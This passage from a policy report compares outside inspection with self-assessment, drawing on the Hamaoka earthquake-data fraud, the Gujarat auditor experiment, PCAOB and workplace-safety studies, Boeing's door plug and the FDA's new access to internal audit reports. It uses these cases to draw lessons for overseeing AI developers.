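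Hamaoka had few records of this kind. Staff gave the contractor instructions in meetings and by email, without a detailed written specification, and did not document why they chose each wave. The contractor's reports left out results for the waves that staff had rejected, but some passages in the surviving documents noted that somebody had swapped waves. Chubu Electric could confirm from these documents that staff had chosen among sets in at least 105 of the 225 cases and had built a set around a chosen wave in three. In interviews, staff put the second number at 80. Staff had reused random numbers from a related simulation in 40 more cases, and the company could not tell what they had done in the other 77.

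### What happened to objections inside the company

In the department that did this work, Chubu Electric had quality-assurance staff who compared submissions with the supporting evidence and looked for errors, and another person who gave final approval. In June 2018 the company added an experienced engineer from outside the ground-motion team, because the NRA had complained that submissions kept omitting necessary evidence.

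In August 2018 people in the department pointed out that the submissions did not explain how the company selected its waves. Others later questioned the swapping and argued that the documents should describe what staff really did. The company changed nothing, and it had no rule requiring the person who approved a submission to check how the team had dealt with the outside engineer's comments. In January 2019 the company told the NRA at a review meeting that it simulated 20 waves and took the one closest to the average.

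Senior management at Chubu Electric dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Satoru Katsuno, the president at the time, knew of the decision not to respond to the 2019 complaint. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Execs Rapped Officials over N-Plant Screening Delay* reports that a committee of outside lawyers did not find that Katsuno had readily approved that decision, but thought he should have considered it more carefully.

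The same committee also found that managers had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the team seeking the permit, which might have pushed staff into wrongdoing, according to *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The people who could have corrected the method would therefore have had to tell their superiors that years of submissions were wrong and that the review would take even longer.

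Internal auditors did not catch the problem either. Chubu Electric concluded that audits of its nuclear quality system had mainly checked whether staff followed the rules, and seldom whether the rules made sense. The company's quality plan required a written procedure for each piece of work, setting out the requirements, steps and records to keep. Nobody had written a detailed one for the design basis ground motion, and the department's quality-assurance staff had not insisted on it. The company's other auditors lacked the expertise to examine technical departments properly, and the company had given too little weight to possible fraud in its risk assessments. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, similarly suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that data this specialised may have escaped oversight within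 the company.

### From the tip to the withdrawn applications

The NRA examined the ground motion at 21 review meetings from July 2015 to September 2023, and at the end of that period it broadly accepted the company's figures. Its reviewers challenged the company's assumptions about faults quite hard, and the May 2018 demand made the estimates more severe. But they trusted that the company had produced the waves using the method it declared. Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company produced them.

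In February 2025 an outsider told the NRA about the fraud. The NRA approached Chubu Electric in May and held four meetings with the company over the next five months. After the first meeting, the department assured the company's president that it could answer the NRA's questions on technical grounds. On 30 October the NRA asked to see the contracts and the contractor's reports, and to check the originals. Less than four weeks later the department told the company's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation for what those reports showed. The company informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

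The NRA had reached this point without a formal order, although the company knew that one could follow. In January 2026 the NRA suspended its review of the reactors, ordered the company to report and decided on a compulsory inspection. Nuclear Engineering International notes that companies face penalties for refusing to cooperate with such an inspection or making false statements in response to such an order.

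The inspection, which began on 26 January, revealed that staff had gathered and rewritten data after the NRA started asking questions in May 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 cases. The company's timeline of those months, in its March report, lists meetings and interviews but no rewriting. Nuclear Engineering International reported in July that the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, had said, "We suspect there was a cover-up." Inspectors also found that staff had chosen from more than 1,000 candidates, and sometimes from nearly 30,000. The company had kept almost no records of how it set the design basis ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

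The lawyers' committee appointed by the company reported in September that it had found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the company's March count because the committee included false explanations and concealment. It is still a strong result for a voluntary outside review, but the committee started work only after the company had confessed and while the NRA was conducting a compulsory inspection.

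Chubu Electric announced on 14 September that it would withdraw both restart applications, though it intends to apply again. Its president and chairman resigned. The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports that the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations on 6 November. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company submitted its plan on 26 November and announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, and said that the former head of the department responsible would return half of two years' salary.

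### Tsuruga 2

At Tsuruga 2, on Japan's west coast, the regulator noticed a problem without being tipped off. To restart the reactor, the Japan Atomic Power Company had to show that no active fault ran beneath it. Its evidence included written descriptions of rock cores, which are cylinders of rock drilled out of the ground. If the material in a fault is soft, the fault may have moved recently.

In February 2020 the NRA's reviewers saw that some of these descriptions differed from those in the company's earlier submissions. Material previously described as unconsolidated was now described as consolidated. The company explained that it had replaced visual descriptions with later results from a microscope. That could be a legitimate update, but the company had overwritten the original observations without telling the NRA. The NRA inspected how the company handled its data and halted the review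 in 2021. In November 2024 it refused permission to restart because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building.

The reviewers could make this comparison because they had the earlier version in their files. At Hamaoka they had received only the finished sets of waves, so they had nothing to compare these with until they asked for the contractor's reports. The cracks in TEPCO's reactors also became known through copies that the operator did not control, in that case GE's.

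### Why the internal checks failed

The basic problem at both TEPCO and Chubu Electric was selective evidence. If the same people choose what goes into a submission and its supporting file, an internal checker who compares the two will find that they agree. An inspector with the power to copy raw records could have demanded every simulation at Hamaoka, or every version of GE's reports. That power would have to extend to contractors, who held the most useful copies in both cases. Inspectors would also have to use it. The NRA could have asked Chubu Electric for the contractor's reports years before it did.

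Another weakness is that audits may only compare documents with other documents, and inspectors' audits can have the same problem. Chubu Electric's search for similar misconduct shows how hard this is to avoid. By March 2026, staff had compared about 44,000 pages of submissions for unit 4 with the supporting documents and searched about 78,000 pages of those documents for improper instructions to contractors. The groups that had written the submissions checked them first, followed by other groups in the nuclear division. They found nothing similar, but the company acknowledged that such a search could not detect fraud that had left no trace in the documents. An inspector with the power to run tests could have simulated a few of the earthquakes again and compared the results with the company's representative waves.

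TEPCO destroyed records, while Chubu Electric mostly failed to create them. Inspectors can guard against destruction by copying records early, before anyone has a reason to remove them. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the NRA asked questions in meetings while Chubu Electric's staff rewrote data. An unannounced visit in May might have secured the original files. Even with full access, inspectors cannot recover a record that never existed, but they could have noticed that Chubu Electric had no detailed written procedure for this work. They could have done so in any year since the review began, without any knowledge of seismology.

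An inspection right would have done less to relieve schedule pressure. Inspectors can add to that pressure because their questions lengthen a shutdown or a review, and at Hamaoka a stricter demand from the regulator led staff to a more blatant form of manipulation. Cheating would have been riskier if staff had expected an inspector to ask for the rejected waves, but giving an honest answer would have been no easier for the team. In 2003, Japan addressed part of the reason for hiding cracks by letting operators keep a cracked component in service if they could show that the damage was tolerable.

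An inspection right might have made the most difference where warnings were dismissed. People inside Chubu Electric had understood the problem by August 2018, more than six years before the NRA heard of it. Inspectors could have found the problem much sooner by interviewing the ground-motion team privately or reviewing how the company had handled internal complaints. Both main cases began with whistleblowers rather than routine inspections. Whistleblowers need some assurance that the regulator will protect them, which the inspector who wrote to the ministry in 2000 did not get.

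## Does independent verification measurably outperform self-assessment?

TEPCO and Chubu Electric became known because their internal checks failed, so their cases cannot show how often such checks fail. Measuring what an outside check adds requires comparing similar companies that outsiders check in different ways, preferably assigned at random. Researchers have made such comparisons in pollution control, financial auditing and workplace safety. The results favour independent checks, but the gain varies greatly with what the outsider can do and the consequences of a bad result.

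### Who hires the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an outside firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator must recertify each audit team every two years, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

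These safeguards did not produce reliable reports. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

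- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

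Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. This let the researchers compare both groups of auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same plants. The table is based on their estimates.

| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
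| According to the recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Excess in the auditor's report | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. The pattern of the readings also makes honest error an unlikely explanation for the rest. For dust in chimney gas, auditors hired by the plants put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but in the rechecks, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. An auditor who wants to avoid questions has little reason to report readings far below the limit, which would explain why so many were just under it.

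Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. This comparison addresses the concern that better auditors might have volunteered for the new arrangement, making it look more effective than it was.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. They excluded from the comparison any plants that were also in a separate experiment on inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average) lower at plants where the researchers had assigned the auditors. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in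 the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had other evidence that those high readings were real.

Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but the researchers stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The results convinced Gujarat's regulator to issue guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

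Both groups in this experiment had outside auditors, so it did not compare outside audits with self-assessment. But it does show that an outside auditor can be almost useless to a regulator when the audited company chooses and pays that auditor. Auditors hired this way reported that about 15% of readings exceeded the limit, when the true share was about 44%.

### More inspections, little more compliance

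In a separate experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) tested whether government inspectors could do better than the auditors just by visiting more often. They doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants, with the regulator assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it thought dirtiest ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the ones it chose. In the researchers' model of the regulator's choices, an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

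This gives some support to the NRC's argument that it can cut routine inspection hours without losing much safety, because if inspectors already know where the trouble is, hours spent elsewhere may achieve little. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The NRC relied on poor information when it inspected Davis-Besse more lightly. Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025) similarly argue in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* that when regulators have limited capacity and companies can game the regulators' methods, improving inspections deters violations more effectively than adding inspections or raising fines.

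### Auditors whom a regulator could not inspect

Financial auditing offers a closer parallel to the dispute over inspection rights. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit US-listed companies. Its inspectors review some of a firm's past audits rather than auditing the companies themselves. They read the working papers and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for the opinions they signed. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Some proposals for overseeing AI developers would copy this model.

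The law also requires the PCAOB to inspect foreign audit firms whose clients have registered securities in the United States, and it began doing so in 2005. Some governments refused to let its inspectors in. As a result, some companies on US markets had auditors the PCAOB could inspect and others on the same markets did not, because of a refusal that the companies and auditors had little say in. Companies in both groups still chose and paid their auditors.

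Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection did better work than auditors who were not. They more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits.

These are indirect measures of quality. Auditors who fear an inspector may issue more warnings to protect themselves, including some unnecessary ones. The countries that kept the PCAOB out may also have differed in other ways that affected audits. The measure of manipulated profits helps with the first problem because it comes from the accounts rather than from what the auditor wrote, but statistical signs of manipulation don't prove it.

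A right to inspect and an actual inspection may have separate effects. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Auditors' first inspections improved these companies' audits beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Because the PCAOB was concerned with the auditors' work for US-listed clients, the auditors seem to have changed how they worked more generally, not just on the audits an inspector might review.

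Investors appear to value the inspections. CFO, a trade publication, reports that Shroff studied 35 countries outside the United States and found that after oversight of their auditors increased, companies raised additional outside capital worth 0.5% of their assets and increased capital spending by 0.3% of assets. Those increases measure trust in the accounts, which can rise faster than their accuracy. Managers also benefited, according to *Does Audit Regulation Improve the Underlying Information Used by Managers?* (Christensen, Lei and colleagues, 2022), which linked the PCAOB's access to more accurate forecasts by the audited companies' managers. If so, outside inspection can improve the information people inside a company use, as well as what outsiders see.

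China was the most important country to refuse PCAOB inspections. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would bar companies from US stock markets if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. Chinese authorities reached an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022, and PCAOB inspectors spent that autumn in Hong Kong examining the work of two firms. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong.

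A serious deficiency here means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. Across all the firms it inspected in 2022, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it reviewed, so seven out of eight is high even for inspections that look for problems. However, eight audits are too few for a reliable rate, and the inspectors did not pick them at random. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the results unacceptable but said they were not unexpected for firms facing inspection for the first time.

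### Inspections and injuries at work

In the pollution and accounting studies, researchers mostly asked whether reports became more truthful. For workplace inspections, they could count injuries.

California's workplace-safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

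Workplaces in the comparison group still had managers responsible for safety, and many presumably did their own checks. The study therefore measures what an outside inspection adds to what a company already does, which is close to the question here. It does not separate the effects of the different parts of an inspection. An employer might fix a dangerous machine because the inspector pointed it out, because of a fine, or because it feared a second visit.

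Employers could also respond to an inspection by recording fewer of the injuries that occur. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because compensation costs also fell, and expensive injuries are harder to hide than small ones.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme of workplace inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes how the programme sent inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, many with injury rates two to four times the national average. As in the earlier study, the regulator had chosen some workplaces at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%. Better targeting could have prevented about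 twice as many.

These random inspections worked noticeably better than the ones in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the extra visits in Gujarat were added to existing inspections, whereas the American studies compared workplaces the regulator had chosen with those it had not. A first visit probably achieves more than a second. Another possible reason is that employers can fix many workplace hazards cheaply once somebody notices them, while a plant that pollutes too much may need expensive equipment.

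### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Self-assessment can still be useful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that discover violations through their own audits, report them promptly and correct them. These companies also commit to preventing the violations from recurring, though some may make that commitment only to reduce the penalty and not follow through.

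Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

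The last result weakens the case that self-policing can reform bad performers. It also supports one part of NEI's plan for nuclear plants, the restriction of self-assessment to good performers. However, the facilities with effective self-policing were the ones under heavy surveillance, and NEI wanted self-assessment to replace some of the surveillance of nuclear plants.

In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected facilities less often after the facilities reported their own violations. Those facilities also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been reasonable. In both studies, companies volunteered rather than being randomly assigned, so those that reported themselves may already have had better managers or more interest in compliance. Statistical matching can only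 partly correct for that.

### Boeing's missing bolts

Boeing checks much of its own work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which authorises a unit of Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft. Boeing pays these employees. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft's flight-control software. The FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

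On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken the plug out in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets behind it, and had closed it again without the bolts. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made one.

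Boeing's inspectors therefore had no prompt to look for the bolts, and the FAA issued the aircraft's certificate. An FAA inspector reading the paperwork would have found nothing about the door plug, much as the NRA's reviewers saw nothing about the rejected waves at Hamaoka. An inspector in the factory that day might have noticed the open plug.

The FAA then spent six weeks auditing 737 production. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits, each of which examines one part of the production process. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed seven of 13. In one, the FAA saw mechanics using a hotel key card to check a door seal. The companies' own quality systems had allowed these production lines to run. Mike Whitaker, the FAA's administrator, told senators that June that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident, relying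 too heavily on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

The 37% failure rate at Boeing is not an estimate of how often manufacturers' own checks fail. The FAA audited this factory because something had gone badly wrong there, and accidents are more likely where standards are poor.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 90 factories would each fail 5% of audits and ten bad ones would each fail 40%, for an average of 8.5%. If an accident is eight times as likely at a bad factory, nearly half of accidents will happen at those ten. A regulator that audits only after accidents will see an average failure rate of about 21%, two and a half times the true average. Auditors may also search harder and interpret the rules more strictly after an accident. But a company that knows auditors are coming can clean up first, so the measured rate for that factory might even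 be too low.

The same caution applies to the count of improper assessments at Hamaoka. Such numbers are good evidence of how much internal checks can miss in a bad case, but the random rechecks in Gujarat are much better evidence of how much they ordinarily miss.

### Which features carry the effect

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not tell from their first experiment which mattered most. They argue that each would have been weak alone. If auditors earned more but nobody rechecked their readings, the auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Rechecking alone would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor.

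Other evidence suggests that rechecking improves audits considerably even when the client still hires the auditor. At the end of the Gujarat experiment, audit firms began to report more accurately at plants that paid them directly if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been rechecked. The researchers treat this finding as tentative, but it fits the PCAOB studies, in which audits improved even though companies still chose and paid their auditors. The PCAOB can punish a firm for poor work, which may partly make up for the auditor's dependence on the client.

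Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped as well. When this began in the second year, the pollution levels in the assigned auditors' reports jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. The timing was not randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump, but the researchers found the same jump under several assumptions about the underlying trend.

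None of these studies tests independent selection and pay without rechecking, so the case for those two measures depends more on reasoning about incentives than on a measured effect.

Accurate reports changed plants' behavior mainly where penalties were likely. Gujarat's regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a pollution reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. The worst polluters cut their pollution, but plants slightly over the limit largely did not. Accurate reports should therefore bring little improvement if the regulator ignores them.

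Access makes rechecking possible, but it achieves little when inspectors go to the wrong places, as Gujarat's extra inspections show. The PCAOB gained access to Chinese audit files because of a threatened sanction, the loss of US stock listings. An inspection right with no penalty for refusal might not have been enough.

Rechecking worked well in Gujarat partly because pollution is easy to measure twice. Two engineers using the same equipment at the same outlet a few days apart should get similar readings. An outside assessor could recheck an AI developer's test results in much the same way, given the same model and settings and the full log of trials. A developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder to recheck, because there is no independent reading to compare it with.

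## Do internal audits become less candid when outsiders can read them?

An internal audit report may contain the fullest account of how an AI developer judged its remaining risk acceptable and who doubted that judgment, so inspectors have good reason to want these reports. Companies in several industries have argued that inspectors should not get them, because auditors will write worse reports if they expect outsiders to read them.

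At the hypothetical developer that discarded 200 test trials, an auditor writing only for the board might say, "The team wrote its rule for discarding trials after seeing the failures, and I suspect the 1% release limit influenced it." If a regulator, a plaintiff's lawyer or a rival might also read the report, the same auditor might write, "Criteria for discarding trials could be better documented." The second version is accurate, but it gives the board little reason to act, and an inspector would learn almost nothing from it. If this happened often, an inspection right could leave the people best placed to fix a fault knowing less about it.

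The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted this argument for decades. In February 2026 it began reading the reports.

### What the FDA agreed not to read

US medical device makers must audit their own quality systems. When the FDA rewrote its quality rules in 1996, many companies asked it not to read the results, citing liability and self-incrimination. The FDA agreed that in routine inspections it would not ask for internal audit reports, audits of suppliers, or senior managers' reviews of how well the system works. It reasoned that holding back "may help ensure that the audits are complete and candid". But Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the FDA to be able to copy the audits and the public to be able to see them, according to The Gray Sheet's *Manufacturer's Internal QS Audit Reports Should Be Public Information*.

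The exemption, at 21 CFR 820.180(c), was fairly narrow. Inspectors could still see the dates of audits, and according to *Quality System Audits*, a senior manager had to certify in writing, on request, that staff had done the audits and made any required corrections. Inspectors could also read records of faults and corrections, even when an internal audit had led to them. Two commenters asked the FDA to treat these records as part of the audit, but it refused because the records bore directly on whether finished devices were safe. For example, if an audit found that a steriliser ran too cool, an inspector could read how the company had investigated and repaired it, but not the auditor's opinion of why staff had missed the problem.

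In a compliance policy guide, the FDA (2007) applied the same approach to every industry it regulates. It would still read audit reports in litigation, under a warrant, or when it had a specific reason to investigate the sponsor or monitor of a clinical trial.

The exemption restricted only the FDA, so a patient suing over a faulty device could still ask a court for the audit report. Some companies have claimed a privilege for self-evaluation, arguing that the public benefits when companies examine themselves honestly, but FindLaw notes that courts have rarely applied it to compliance audits. Auditors at device companies therefore always had to consider that someone suing the company might read their reports.

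### Why the exemption ended

The new rule adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. Many commenters asked the FDA to keep the exemption, and several said audit reports would not stay complete or useful without it. The FDA replied in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that it wanted its rules to match those of other countries, where regulators and outside auditors already read these reports. It added that companies keep the reports anyway and could easily provide them. FDA investigators had also long been able to see the complaints and faults that managers reviewed, and the corrective actions that followed audits.

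These answers respond well to a complaint about paperwork, but they do not settle whether auditors will write less. On that point the FDA said only that robust audits were fundamental to the culture of quality it expected of companies. Its comparison of itself with other readers is also imperfect, because some of those readers are auditors hired by the company who can at worst withhold a certificate, whereas the FDA can publish a warning letter, seize products or refer a case to prosecutors. If investigators could already see the faults and corrections, companies could also fairly ask what more the agency expected to learn from the reports.

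### What has happened since February 2026

FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the agency intends to review the formerly exempt reports. The agency also says that investigators may read records made before the rule took effect, which apparently includes audits that staff wrote while the exemption was in force. Someone may read an audit report years after it was written, so staff have less reason to trust a promise of confidentiality if the regulator can withdraw it for old documents.

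It is unclear how often investigators will use this power. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) explains that the most thorough inspections cover every applicable element of a quality system, including internal audits, while others may cover only one element in each of six areas. Keisha Thomas, an FDA official, indicated at a conference in May that investigators would need a reason to open these files, such as violations in risk management (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). They may often have one, because risk management is now the most common subject of inspectors' citations, at more than 20% of the total, according to FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here* (2026).

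The old policy guide adds to the confusion. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that the FDA still listed it as current the day after the new rule took effect. The FDA has added a notice referring device makers to the new rule, but the promise not to read audits remains in the text below.

The evidence on candour so far is mainly remarks by two lawyers at the May conference, which Eglovitch reported. Jaimi Gaffe of Johnson & Johnson said the company had trained staff on the change and was being "more careful" with the language of internal audits, so that they presented the context accurately. Philip Desjardins of Arnold & Porter said nobody had raised the issue with him yet and it was too early to know the outcome. Gaffe's remark is consistent with audits becoming less candid, but more careful language can also be more accurate. An auditor might leave out a poorly supported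 suspicion, and the company loses something only if the suspicion was right.

The FDA had done only about 100 inspections under the new rule by then. It can now compare a company's audits from before and after the change, so it could eventually test the argument. The earlier audits would have to date from before January 2024, when the FDA announced the rule and gave companies two years to prepare. If companies recorded fewer faults in later audits, or described them more vaguely, while complaints about their devices held steady, the argument would look much stronger.

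### Privilege and penalty relief for environmental audits

By the early 1980s, fear of disclosure was discouraging some American companies from auditing their compliance with environmental law. In 1986 the EPA said it would not routinely request audit reports, but it offered no tangible incentive to disclose their contents, according to Wolf (2003). The agency introduced penalty relief for self-reported violations in 1995.

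Many states went further and made audit reports privileged, which lets a company keep them out of evidence in legal proceedings. Oregon passed such a law in 1993. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) counts 21 states with some form of audit privilege. Some states also gave companies immunity for harms they had discovered and corrected.

Pfaff and Sanchirico treat self-auditing as a problem of two incentives, one to look for violations and one to fix them. In an example with invented numbers, a company has a hidden violation that carries a $1 million fine, and an inspector has a 10% chance of finding it, so the expected fine is $100,000. If the company audits itself and the inspector reads the report, the fine becomes nearly certain, so the audit raises the expected fine by about $900,000. Privilege prevents this increase by keeping the report from the inspector. Waiving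 the fine if the company reports and repairs the violation also prevents it, and the regulator learns about the problem.

Neither policy ensures a repair. If the repair costs $300,000, the company saves money by keeping quiet and accepting the expected fine of $100,000. More frequent inspections or a larger fine would make keeping quiet less profitable. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them closely.

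The EPA opposed the state privilege laws, arguing that audit reports rarely served as evidence and that auditing had spread rapidly without privilege. According to Naymark, the agency also threatened to take back powers it had delegated to states whose privileges it considered too generous. An early comparison found no significant difference in auditing rates between states with the privilege and states without it, which supports the EPA's doubts.

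The EPA's own policy has a mixed record. In an early version of their study of self-reporting, Toffel and Short found evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean past records. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, found no significant evidence that the policy had improved overall compliance with hazardous-waste rules. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed were typically relatively minor.

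Companies may have had good reasons not to disclose serious violations. Critics noted that the policy was only a guideline, so a company could not enforce the promised reduction in fines, and that the reduction applied only to the part based on the gravity of the offence. It is also possible that companies with serious violations never audited themselves.

Hester (2022) writes that no comprehensive data show whether such privileges promote good behaviour or hinder enforcement. The existing studies count audits, disclosures and violations, which are only indirect measures of candour, because a company could audit just as often while writing much less down.

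### Reports that regulators can read but not publish

INPO lets NRC staff read its plant evaluations but keeps them from the public. It also gave the NRC reports on incidents at nuclear plants, on condition that the agency not release them. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked for those reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if agencies made it public.

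INPO's arrangement suggests that a company can share a fairly frank assessment with its regulator when the public cannot see it. But the NRC can read every plant's evaluations, so nobody can tell whether INPO's teams would write more if it could not.

Aviation also shows the harm secrecy can do. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the approach in a similar way. The crew reported the incident to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

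The FAA set up a national reporting system the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it promptly. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

In a later programme, airline employees submit reports to a committee that includes an FAA representative. The FAA can therefore read these reports, but it limits penalties for what employees admit, except in cases such as deliberate violations. Federal rules also restrict their public release.

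These programmes suggest that people will report their own mistakes to a regulator if the consequences are limited. They are weaker evidence about audits, because a pilot who reports a mistake gains personal protection, while an internal auditor reports other people's mistakes and usually gains nothing. A large number of reports also does not show that people are reporting their worst mistakes.

### Which records the argument protects

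An inspector may want to know that an audit took place, to see what faults it found and how they were corrected, or to read the audit report itself. The strength of the candour argument differs greatly between these three cases.

Concern about candor gives almost no reason to hide an audit's date or procedure, but this information is the least useful to an inspector. Chubu Electric, for example, could have truthfully certified that it audited its nuclear quality system, even though those audits missed the manipulation of earthquake data.

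The argument that outside access reduces candour is also fairly weak for records of faults and corrections. Staff at American nuclear plants know that NRC inspectors can read their condition reports, yet those at Davis-Besse attached a photograph of rust-coloured deposits to one. Some of the plant's other records were false, so access does not guarantee honesty. Device makers also kept correction records that FDA inspectors could read throughout the years when their internal audit reports were exempt from routine inspection.

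Candour can still suffer if inspectors can read correction records but not audit reports. A manager may prefer to leave an awkward finding in the report rather than start a formal correction, and inspectors will then see only the problems that the company chose to act on.

Keeping the report closed protects the auditor's opinions, the part an auditor is most likely to soften for an outsider. It also hides disagreements between auditors and managers. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* even allows a maker of finished drugs to discard a routine audit report once it has verified all the corrections, though it must keep the records of those corrections. If the company wrongly concluded that a finding needed no correction, a later inspector might have no report to consult, even with a warrant.

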